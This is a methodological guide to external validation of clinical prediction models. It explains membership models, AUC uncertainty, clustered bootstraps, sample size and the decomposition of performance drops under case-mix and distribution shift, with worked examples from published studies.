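Whatever the design, the tester should start with a table with one column for each corpus. Its rows should include age, sex, the frequency of the outcome, every input that can be summarised, the share of missing values and each part of the collection design.

It can be hard to tell from a table which of two samples differs more from the source. In the blood-clot study by Debray and colleagues, for example, 22% of the source patients had a clot. One outside sample had similar patients, but only 16% had a clot. In another, clots were about as common as in the source (23%), but a larger share of patients had cancer (13% against 6%) and a smaller share had an abnormal blood test (52% against 69%).

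A membership model summarises the table in one number, its AUC. The tester combines the two corpora, labels each record by the corpus it came from, and trains a classifier to predict the label. Debray and colleagues used logistic regression and recommend including at least the original model's inputs and the outcome. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* uses the same method and adds gender. A flexible classifier can memorise its training records, so the tester should calculate the AUC on other records.

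The closer the membership model's AUC is to 0.5, the more alike the two corpora are. The sample mentioned earlier, which had fewer clots, had an AUC of only 0.56, while the one with more cancer had 0.68, so the second differed more overall. If the developers will not share individual records, the means and covariances of the inputs are enough to fit an approximate membership model, though it may miss subtle differences.

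A membership model's result depends on which variables and people the tester includes. If one corpus contains only people under 50 and the other only people over 60, a model that receives age will score 1 even if the corpora are otherwise identical. Leaving age out, or running the model on people of the same age, is more informative. Glocker and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which study a scan came from, using people matched on age and sex. The classifiers were right 80% to 99% of the time, depending on how the researchers had processed the scans, although the researchers could not see obvious differences between the scans.

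A high AUC does not mean that the original model will do badly. In the blood-clot study, the two outside samples that differed most from the source had membership AUCs of 0.71 and 0.68, yet the diagnostic model did better on them (0.82 and 0.85) than on the source patients (0.79). The aneurysm studies show no clear relation between the two figures either:

| Study left out | Patients | Membership AUC | AUC for predicting recovery |
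|---|---|---|---|
| MASH | 1,484 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

SHOP and IMASH were almost equally different from the other studies, but the model did best on one and worst on the other.

### A large shift without a drop

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) found the same thing in a more controlled setting. It tested an unchanged model that classifies small images of tissue as tumour or normal. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two with different scanners and staining served as outside sites. Half the images at every site showed tumour, so differences in tumour frequency could not affect the comparison.

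To measure ordinary variation, Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from the reference hospitals and compared each with the full reference set. They did the same with 20 batches from each outside site. A membership model's AUC was about twice as high for the outside batches as for the reference batches. If the AUC for the reference batches was about 0.5, as it should be, the model could identify outside images almost perfectly. Two other measures of distance were about 25 times their usual value at both sites.

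The tumour model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one site and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By Mahalanobis distance, the site where AUC rose was the more unusual, at about 270 times the ordinary variation compared with 130 at the other.

A large shift need not cause a large drop in performance, because a measure of shift counts every change in the images, including changes that the model ignores. A different shade of stain makes a site easy to recognise, but it does no harm if the model relies on the shape of the cells. The 20 batches from each site agreed closely, but each site's batches came from one hospital and one scanner, so the study amounts to two observations. That is enough to show that a large shift can occur without a large drop, but not to estimate how often a large shift does cause one.

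### Tests in which several things changed at once

#### Depression in people with multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis and depression can both make speech slow and harsh. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained on the general population could detect depression in people with multiple sclerosis. They trained the models on English interviews and tested them on 50 Swiss German speakers with mild multiple sclerosis, who described the weather and recalled a memory prompted by the word "grass". The language, illness, task, recording method and depression questionnaire all differed between the training and test data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much the language, the recordings or the disease contributed to the change in performance.

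Their main score is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best model scored 73% on English speakers, and the best in the test of generalisation scored 66%, which the researchers describe as moderate generalisability. However, only four of the 50 people with multiple sclerosis were depressed. The 66% also appears to include the English test speakers, because every sensitivity reported for that test is a multiple of 1/17, and the two groups together had 17 depressed people, 13 of them English speakers.

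The results for the best model after the researchers selected its inputs are more worrying. Its sensitivity was 100% on the English speakers alone (13 out of 13) and 76% in the combined test (13 out of 17). If the same fitted model was used in both tests, it missed all four depressed people with multiple sclerosis. The researchers do not report this, but it follows from the percentages, and it means that the 66% is no evidence that such models work in people with the disease. Even if the model had found all four, four people are too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

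#### German speech and American hospital patients

An earlier test changed nearly as much but had a more informative result. In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015) trained models on German speech from AVEC, a public competition in recognising emotion and depression, and applied them to conversations between clinicians and patients admitted to hospital because of suicide risk. The language, setting, speakers and recording conditions all differed. Some of the models' predictions still correlated with the patients' scores on HAM-D, a depression scale that clinicians fill in.

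When many things change at once, success is easier to interpret than failure. If the predictions had been useless, any of the changes could have been responsible. Some predictions worked, so at least part of the signal probably survived all the changes together. The predictions also correlated with whether a recording came from a patient's admission or release, which is useful evidence because the patient's language and usual voice were the same both times. But only some of the models succeeded, and a correlation with severity does not show that a model could separate depressed from non-depressed people accurately enough for clinical use.

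#### Appendicitis at two German hospitals

Even two hospitals in the same country can differ in many ways. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf:

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 11.5 | 10.1 |
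| Appendix visible on ultrasound | 64.5% | 24.3% |
| Signs of peritonitis | 38.4% | 64.1% |
| Had appendicitis | 57.2% | 76.2% |
| Had surgery | 38.4% | 80.5% |
| AUC of the best model for diagnosis | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The Düsseldorf children were younger because general surgeons at that hospital treated patients aged 14 and over. Much else was different too, so a tester can't conclude from the age difference alone that appendicitis is harder to diagnose in younger children. Doctors from other surgical specialties admitted some of the patients, and the hospital performed and documented ultrasound differently. The ultrasound difference probably matters a lot, because the visibility and diameter of the appendix were among the model's three most important inputs. Family doctors in Düsseldorf also tended to refer children only once appendicitis was fairly clear, and some of the children arrived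 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the higher frequency of appendicitis contributed to the drop. A change in frequency alone can't lower the AUC, but selective referral could have lowered it by changing which children without appendicitis reached the hospital.

The labels may also have contributed to the drop. Children who had surgery got their diagnosis from a laboratory examination of the appendix. For the others, the researchers used a rule based on a symptom score and the diameter of the appendix, both of which were also inputs to the model. A model can learn to reproduce such a rule, which makes its diagnoses look more accurate than they are. The rule supplied the label for about 62% of the children in Regensburg but only about 20% in Düsseldorf, so some of the drop could come from an inflated result in Regensburg.

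The test therefore shows that this model performs worse at a hospital with Düsseldorf's patients and practices, but not why. Age bands would help to check whether the absence of teenagers in Düsseldorf explains the drop. About a quarter of the Regensburg children were roughly 14 or older. If the researchers recalculated the reference AUC without them and it stayed near 0.96, they could rule out that explanation.

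## Running the test: what stays fixed and how uncertain the result is

After choosing a target corpus, the tester runs the model on it without changing anything and calculates how far chance could have moved the result. Most mistakes at this stage are small adjustments that testers don't think of as training.

### The procedure

1. Save the model's weights and the exact version of every program that handles the data before the model does. For a depression model that reads transcripts, this includes the speech recogniser, which its maker may update between the source test and the target test.
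2. Save the preprocessing rules, such as how to trim silence from a recording and what to do about missing values.
3. Save the scaling constants. Many models expect each feature minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, and both numbers should come from the training data.
4. Choose the decision threshold using source data from people outside the reference test, and write it down before looking at any target results.
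5. Check that nobody appears both in the reference test or target corpus and in the data behind the model or its threshold.
6. Run the same code on the held-out source data and on the target corpus.
7. Report AUC, sensitivity and specificity at the saved threshold, and calibration, for each whole corpus and for each age band.

Step 5 applies to people as well as recordings. Suppose a woman with depression recorded six sessions, and a random split puts four of them in the training data and two in the reference test. The model may then classify her correctly because it recognises her voice or her favourite topics. This raises the source AUC but not the target AUC, because nobody in the target corpus appears in the training data, so the drop looks larger than it is. Tuning the model on the reference test has the same effect. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a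 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, rules out both by defining test data as data that share no participants with the training data and play no part in tuning or choosing the model.

Some commercial models run only on the developer's server, so the tester cannot save the weights. The best substitute is to record the version number and run both corpora within a few days of each other.

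Statisticians disagree about step 7. Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models, because they force a threshold on predictions that are meant to be probabilities. When a decision depends on a threshold, they prefer net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting each false positive by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive. The tester can then compare the model with treating everybody and treating nobody. But sensitivity and specificity at the saved threshold are worth reporting alongside net benefit, because they show whether a whole population's scores have moved up or down, which AUC can't show.

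To assess calibration, Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk and reporting summary numbers such as the ratio of observed to expected outcomes and the calibration slope. Both should be 1, and the slope falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. Their heart attack model, which overestimated risks above 0.2, had a good ratio but a slope of 0.72. Many researchers divide patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot only those. That would have hidden most of this model's problem, because nine of the ten groups lay below 0.2.

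### Using target data without retraining

A tester can leave the weights alone and still adapt the model to the target corpus, most commonly by choosing the threshold there. Suppose that, at its saved threshold, a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 in the source population. In the target population it ranks people almost as well, but everyone's score is higher, perhaps because the people are older and their voices are hoarser. At the saved threshold, sensitivity might then be 0.87 and specificity 0.53, so a clinic would flag nearly half of the people who don't have the condition. If the tester instead uses the equal-error point, the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are the same in the target corpus, both will be about 0.73, and the results won't show the high false-positive rate the clinic would get with the saved threshold.

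The equal-error figures are a reasonable summary of how well the model ranks people, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Rutowski and colleagues report their sensitivity and specificity at an equal-error point. But a clinic that installed the model would not get those figures, because nobody can find the equal-error point without local people whose diagnosis is already known. Picking the threshold with the best result, such as the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, adds another bias, because part of the best result in a small corpus is luck.

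A tester who has labelled people from the target population can use some of them to choose a new threshold and the rest to test it. This experiment is useful as long as the report also gives the result for the saved threshold.

Rescaling the features with the target corpus's own means and standard deviations is easier to overlook because it doesn't use labels. It can help by removing differences in recording equipment, such as a cheaper microphone that makes every recording quieter. But it can also remove real information. If depressed people speak more quietly and the target corpus contains more of them, rescaling makes their quietness look normal.

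The effect on the results depends on the model. In a linear model, new means shift everyone's score by the same amount, which can greatly improve or worsen the sensitivity and specificity at the saved threshold but can't change the AUC. New standard deviations change how much each feature counts, so the AUC can go up or down. In a neural network, either change can alter the ranking. Some networks rescale by accident because their batch normalisation layers use the averages of the data passing through unless the tester switches the network to its evaluation setting. In all these cases, a person's score depends on who else is in the corpus, so a clinic could not score its first patient in the same way.

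The mistake that inflates the result most is to try several models on the target corpus and report only the best. Suppose ten models all have a true AUC of 0.78 in the target population, and the corpus is small enough that each measured AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the ten errors were independent, the best model would score 0.86 on average. Models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the best model would average about 0.81. A developer who uses the target score to decide when to stop training or which speech recogniser to use inflates the result in the same way. The tester should choose the model by its source results, or report the results of all ten.

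### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error of an AUC measures how much it would vary if the tester repeated the study with new people from the same population. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that needs only the AUC and two counts:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

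Here θ is the AUC, n₁ is the number of people with the condition and n₀ the number without it. Q₁ is the chance that two random people with the condition both score higher than one random person without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random person with the condition scores higher than two random people without it. The tester can estimate both from the AUC alone:

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)  and  Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

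These shortcuts assume that the scores follow a negative exponential distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave nearly the same standard error. A 95% interval is roughly the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval becomes unreliable when the AUC is close to 1 or the groups are very small, because the distribution of the AUC estimate is then lopsided.

If the source test and the target corpus contain different people, their errors are independent and the variances add. The interval for the drop is therefore

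(θ_S − θ_T) ± 1.96 × √(SE_S² + SE_T²)

where S marks the source test and T the target corpus. Here is an example with invented counts:

| | Source test | Target corpus |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition (n₁) | 120 | 40 |
| People without it (n₀) | 280 | 110 |
| AUC (θ) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Q₁ | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| Q₂ | 0.767 | 0.684 |
| Standard error | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 95% interval | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.87 |

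For the target corpus, θ² is 0.608, so the formula gives a variance of (0.172 + 39 × 0.0309 + 109 × 0.0752) / 4,400 = 0.00218 and a standard error of 0.047. The standard error of the drop is √(0.024² + 0.047²) = 0.052. The drop is 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The model may do slightly better in the target population than in the source population, or it may have lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

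Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 people with the condition in the target corpus. Adding an unlimited number of people without the condition would reduce the standard error of the target AUC only from 0.047 to 0.043. Quadrupling both groups, to 600 people in total, would halve the standard error, but the interval for the drop would still run from −0.01 to 0.13.

Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.825 requires 176 people with the condition and 176 without it in each corpus. Many target corpora are smaller than that, so a drop that is "not statistically significant" is often one that the test was too small to detect. To show that a drop is small, the tester has to set a margin in advance and rule out any drop larger than it.

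### Several recordings from one person

The formula assumes that every record comes from a different person. Speech and sensor corpora often contain several recordings of each person, and these tend to be similar, so the tester learns less from the tenth recording of one person than from the first recording of another.

The design effect, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the factor by which this repetition increases the variance:

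design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of records per person. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. For an AUC, the relevant variance is that of the model's scores among records with the same diagnosis. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

If the 150 recordings in the example's target corpus came from 50 people with three recordings each, and the ICC was 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The 150 recordings would then be equivalent to about 68 independent ones. The standard error of the target AUC would rise from 0.047 to 0.069, and the interval for the drop would widen to between −0.08 and 0.20.

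If one person's recordings all got the same score, the ICC would be 1 and extra recordings would add no information. Even a tiny ICC can matter when each person supplies many records, as with a smartwatch. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of 100 records per group and an ICC of 0.01, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

Sometimes a dataset doesn't show which records belong to the same person. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* had this problem with 1,813 hospital episodes. The researchers tried averages of one to three episodes per patient and intraclass correlations from 0 to 0.5, and recorded how strongly episodes from the same patient would have to be correlated before each result lost statistical significance. A tester with anonymous recordings could do the same for a drop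 in performance.

The design effect is only an approximation for AUC, and people rarely all have the same number of recordings. It is better to use a bootstrap that resamples people:

1. From a corpus of K people, draw K people at random, putting each one back after drawing, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the recordings of each person drawn, as many times as that person came up, and calculate the AUC.
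3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

To get a 95% interval for the drop in AUC, the tester does this separately in the source test set and the target corpus, subtracts the target AUC from the source AUC each time, and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 subjects with six records each, an ICC of about 0.45, and a diagnosis that stayed the same across each subject's records. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single records, produced 95% intervals that contained the true AUC only about 75% of the time. Resampling subjects raised this to about 94%. With an ICC of 0.98, the ordinary intervals contained the true AUC only 55–57% of the time. The mistake is easy to make because pROC, a popular package for calculating AUC, resamples single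 records.

In the same simulations, the design effect overstated how much wider the intervals needed to be. At an ICC of 0.45, it predicts that correct intervals are 1.8 times as wide as ordinary ones. They were about 1.7 times as wide when each subject's diagnosis stayed the same, and 1.5 times when it could change between records. In the same study's real data, 364 blood samples from 72 pigs, resampling by pig and by sample gave intervals of almost equal width, although the ICC was again about 0.45. Repeated records therefore don't always widen the interval much, but the tester has to run the bootstrap to find out.

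### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist that replaced a 2015 version. In it, Collins and colleagues ask testers to justify the size of the test sample, compare the people in it with those in the development data, and give the number of participants and outcomes in each analysis. Testers should also report a confidence interval with every performance estimate, including those for important subgroups, and describe any updates to the model, such as recalibration.

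The checklist requires only developers to explain how they chose a threshold. This gap matters for portability tests because someone who tests an existing model and picks a new threshold on the target corpus could complete the checklist without reporting that choice, unless they count the new threshold as an update to the model. The checklist also covers only what researchers report, not how they should run the test.

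Researchers often leave out details of how they tested a model. The systematic review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* notes that many studies lacked information on calibration, thresholds or how they kept test data out of training. The reviewers judged the risk of bias with an older tool because the newer one for AI would mostly have detected missing information.

The traditional advice on sample size comes from studies such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which recommends at least 100 people with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how spread out its predictions are. It recommends deciding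 how narrow each confidence interval should be and calculating the number of people from that.

Their example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. They assumed an AUC of 0.77 and deterioration in 43% of patients. Estimating the AUC to within an interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope to within an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, of whom 408 deteriorate. A test large enough for AUC may therefore be much too small for calibration. When Riley and colleagues simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients each, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0% to 30%.

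If the target corpus already exists, the tester can run the same calculation in reverse to find out how wide the intervals will be, which is worth doing before paying for the data.

These calculations require a guess at the AUC, which is what the test is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace the guess with a range of plausible values. The tester can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% probability that the interval will be no wider than 0.1, instead of one that gives a width of 0.1 on average. This seems especially sensible for portability tests, where the size of the drop in performance is unknown beforehand.

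There is also uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out. Had the developers trained the model on a different sample of the same size, they would have got a somewhat different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, add this to the interval. They trained a model of deaths after heart attacks on 1,231 patients in one region and tested it on 1,717 in another:

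| | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval including training uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.732 to 0.828 | 0.718 to 0.842 |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 |

The AUC interval widens by about a quarter, and the slope interval roughly doubles. The usual interval is right for a clinic that will install this exact model. A researcher who wants to conclude that models trained this way generalize to older people needs the wider one, as does a developer who plans to retrain the model every year.

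### Age bands need their own intervals

A corpus that is large enough overall can still have far too few people in each age band. Suppose the target corpus in the worked example includes 30 people aged 80 and over, eight of whom have the condition. If the model's AUC for them is also 0.78, its standard error is 0.106 and the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99, so the model could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect for this group. To get an interval 0.1 wide at the same AUC and prevalence, the tester would need about 500 people in that band, about 130 of them with the condition.

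Estimates alone can be misleading. In *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed model for detecting significant prostate cancer at two outside hospitals. Its AUC was 0.872 in the men used to develop it, 0.832 (interval 0.733 to 0.917) in 91 men at the first hospital, and 0.880 (interval 0.690 to 1.000) in 29 men at the second. The interval for the 29 men extends lower, so their result is compatible with a larger loss of performance than the interval for the 91 men allows, even though the estimates alone suggest a small loss at the first hospital and none at the second.

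The correct way to compare two age bands is to calculate the difference between their AUCs, with its own interval. As long as nobody appears in both bands, the formula for the difference between two corpora applies. Some testers instead compare which drops are statistically significant, but a drop that is significant among people in their seventies and not among people in their eighties doesn't show that the model works better for the older group, which may simply contain fewer people.

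The tester should fix the limits of the age bands before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester can usually find limits that make the model look good or bad at almost any age.

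## Separating a harder population from a model that no longer fits

A model can have a lower AUC in a new population even if every risk it predicts there is correct. Suppose a model gives everyone their true risk of having a condition, and that in one population, half the people have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk. If we randomly pick one person with the condition and one without, the first comes from the high-risk half with probability 0.9, and the second comes from the low-risk half with probability 0.9. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.81 and gives both people the same score with probability 0.18. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

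In another population, half the people have a 60% risk and half have a 40% risk. The same calculation gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. In both populations, half the people have the condition and the model predicts each person's risk correctly.

A model's AUC can be lower in the target population than in the source because the target population has a narrower case-mix, which makes it harder to rank. When everyone's risk is similar, people with the condition look much like people without it, and no model with the same inputs could rank them better. AUC can also drop because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, so the model gives its inputs the wrong weights. Comparing the two AUCs doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

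A simple check is to compare how spread out the model's predictions are in the two samples. Statisticians usually measure this as the standard deviation of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. In the blood-clot study, Debray and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.45 in the source patients and 1.47 in the outside sample that resembled them. The predictions were more spread out in the other two outside samples, which helps explain why the model ranked patients better there than in the source. But spread alone doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

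### Two benchmark AUCs

The model-based AUC is the AUC that the unchanged model would have in the target sample if all its predicted probabilities were correct there. To calculate it, the tester:

1. runs the model on everyone in the target sample and records the predicted probabilities;
2. draws a simulated outcome for each person, so that someone with a predicted risk of 30% gets the condition with a probability of 30%;
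3. calculates the AUC of the predictions against the simulated outcomes;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times and takes the average.

The simulation doesn't use the real outcomes, so a change in the relation between inputs and outcome can't affect its result. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, replace the simulation with a formula. They measure the effect of case-mix as the difference between the model-based AUC in the source and in the target. Using the observed AUC for the source instead could mislead. If a model's predictions are too extreme even in the source population, its model-based AUC will be too high in both populations, and the tester would mistake part of that error for an effect of case-mix. Many neural networks make predictions that are too extreme,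 so their developers need to calibrate them on source data first.

The tester gets the refitted AUC by fitting a model of the same kind, with the same inputs, to the target sample's real outcomes and measuring its AUC. This is a simple form of retrained reference. If the refitted AUC is much higher than the unchanged model's AUC, the old coefficients rank people badly and new ones would do better.

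The refitted AUC requires a target sample large enough to train on. A model refitted on a small sample overfits, so its AUC on the same people is too high. The tester can avoid this with cross-validation, fitting the model on some of the people, testing it on the others, and rotating the groups. But 161 seniors are too few to refit a language model with millions of weights. The tester could refit only the last layer, and the AUC would then measure what refitting that layer can recover.

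### Two ways to misread an AUC

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated patients with a single input. The log-odds of the outcome equalled the input multiplied by a coefficient, which was 3 in the source population. The researchers fitted a model to a source sample, tested it on a target sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. These are their median results with 200 patients in each sample:

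| | Same population | Narrower case-mix, same effect | Wider case-mix, weaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the input in the target | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient in the target | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AUC in the source | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC in the target | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Model-based AUC in the target | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Refitted AUC in the target | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

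The AUC falls by 0.04 when the case-mix is narrower, even though the model is correct. The model-based AUC falls by the same amount, so case-mix explains the whole drop.

When the case-mix widens and the input's effect weakens by a third, the AUC stays the same. In this simulation, the AUC depends on the input's coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation, and that product is 3 both before the change (3 × 1) and after it (2 × 1.5). If the effect had not weakened, the wider case-mix would have raised the AUC to 0.96.

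No model using this input alone could reach an AUC of 0.96 in that target population. Refitting leaves the AUC at 0.92, because changing the size of a single positive coefficient doesn't change anyone's rank, but it would correct the probabilities. The old model's predictions are too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 2/3, and a tester could detect this by checking calibration but not from the AUC.

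Nieboer and colleagues also used real data. They took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and the reaction of the pupils. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Five of those studies show how differently the same AUC can be interpreted:

| Study | AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC | Spread of predictions relative to the source |
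|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

The AUCs in SLIN and SAP are almost equal, but the SLIN patients were a harder group for any model with these inputs, while new coefficients would have raised the AUC in SAP by 0.05. The AUC of 0.72 in HIT I is slightly above the source result, but the model should have done better there because the patients were much more varied than those in the source.

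In APOE, the three inputs predicted death much better than the model's probabilities implied. Nieboer and colleagues count this as a failure of the model to transport. Its probabilities probably need correcting, but a clinic that only wanted to rank patients could use the model as it is. The researchers don't give intervals for the benchmark values, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance.

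When the target sample has too few outcomes to refit the whole model, the tester can use them to estimate only a calibration intercept and slope, correct the predictions with these, and recalculate the model-based AUC. Van Klaveren and colleagues did this with a similar brain-injury model, developed on 1,716 patients in Europe and tested on 3,135 elsewhere. The model-based AUC was 0.85 in Europe. Elsewhere it was 0.83 before the correction and 0.78 after. Case-mix therefore explains about 0.02 of the total fall of 0.07, and the other 0.05 comes from predictions that did not fit the new patients. The correction treats all inputs alike, so it can miss a change in which some inputs matter more and others less.

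Van Amsterdam suggests a rule for models that forecast an outcome from its causes. If the AUC changes but calibration holds, the case-mix has probably changed and the model may not need refitting. A marked change in calibration deserves investigation.

### Why a single test of the AUC misled

Wang and Lee (2015), in *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation*, proposed a test that gives one p-value for whether a model can be used in a new population. The tester shuffles people between the source and target samples, keeping the numbers with and without the condition in each sample fixed. The tester then trains a new model on the shuffled source sample and measures its AUC on the shuffled target sample. After hundreds of shuffles, the p-value is the share of these AUCs that are lower than the original model's AUC on the original target sample. Wang and Lee conclude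 that the model may need updating if the p-value is below 0.05, and that it may otherwise be used in the new population.

In simulations, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time when the populations were the same and up to 93% of the time when they differed. The AUC fell in every simulated pair of differing populations, so the simulations did not cover cases where two differences cancel out.

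Nieboer and colleagues tried this on simulated data. When the case-mix was wider and the effect weaker, the model was wrong, but the test raised an alarm in only 1–3% of simulations. When the only change was a narrower case-mix, the model was still right, yet the test raised a false alarm in 18% of simulations with 40 patients per sample and 39% with 200. Larger samples make these false alarms more likely because the test reacts to any fall in AUC, whatever the cause. Among the brain-injury studies, the test raised an alarm for SLIN, where the patients were simply harder to rank, but not for HIT I (p = 0.90).

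### Splitting a drop in average loss

The benchmark AUCs show whether a model's predictions still fit, but not which people cause the drop. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method that divides a drop in performance into three parts. It uses average loss, where loss is any measure of error for one person, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one.

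The method compares the source distribution P and the target distribution Q with a shared distribution S, which consists mainly of inputs that are common in both. Write R_P(x) for the model's average loss on source people with inputs x, R_Q(x) for its average loss on target people with the same inputs, and E for an average over the distribution in the subscript. Then the increase in loss from source to target is the sum of three terms:

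- harder mix: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- changed relation: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- unfamiliar inputs: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

Here is an invented example in which the only input that matters is the length of a recording:

| | Long recordings | Short recordings | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source corpus | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the target corpus | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Error rate in the source | 10% | 30% | 14% |
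| Error rate in the target | 15% | 35% | 31% |

The shared distribution here is half long recordings and half short ones. On that mix, the error rate would be 20% in the source and 25% in the target. The rise from 14% to 31% splits into 6 points for the harder mix (14 to 20), 5 for the changed relation (20 to 25) and 6 for unfamiliar inputs (25 to 31). Short recordings are hard in both corpora and make up most of the target but little of the source, so they contribute to both the harder mix and the unfamiliar inputs.

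#### Finding the shared distribution

Cai and colleagues define the density of S as proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source and target. This is high only where both are high. Nobody can sample from S directly, so the tester weights the people in the two corpora to resemble it:

1. Train a membership model on the inputs, leaving out the outcome.
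2. Let π be the membership model's probability that a record came from the target corpus, and α the target corpus's share of all the records.
3. Weight each source record by π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and each target record by (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each corpus. These averages are E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], and the ordinary averages supply the rest.

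When the source and target corpora are the same size, a source record's weight is proportional to the probability that a record like it came from the target. In each corpus, the records most similar to those in the other get the most weight.

#### What each term suggests doing

If the harder mix explains most of the drop, the source corpus already contains the difficult cases, and the developer can give them more weight in training. If unfamiliar inputs are the main cause, the developer should collect data on people who were rare or absent in the source. If the changed-relation term is large, the developer needs labelled data from the target population or new inputs that explain why similar people have different outcomes.

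Cai and colleagues tested this advice on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained one on people in West Virginia and tested it on people in Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They trained two others on samples skewed towards young people and tested them on the general population:

| Training data and test data | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
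|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, tested on Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 and under, tested on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 and under, tested on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The terms are in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 1 point. For Maryland they add up to 8.4 points, which matches the fall from 70% to 61%, allowing for rounding.

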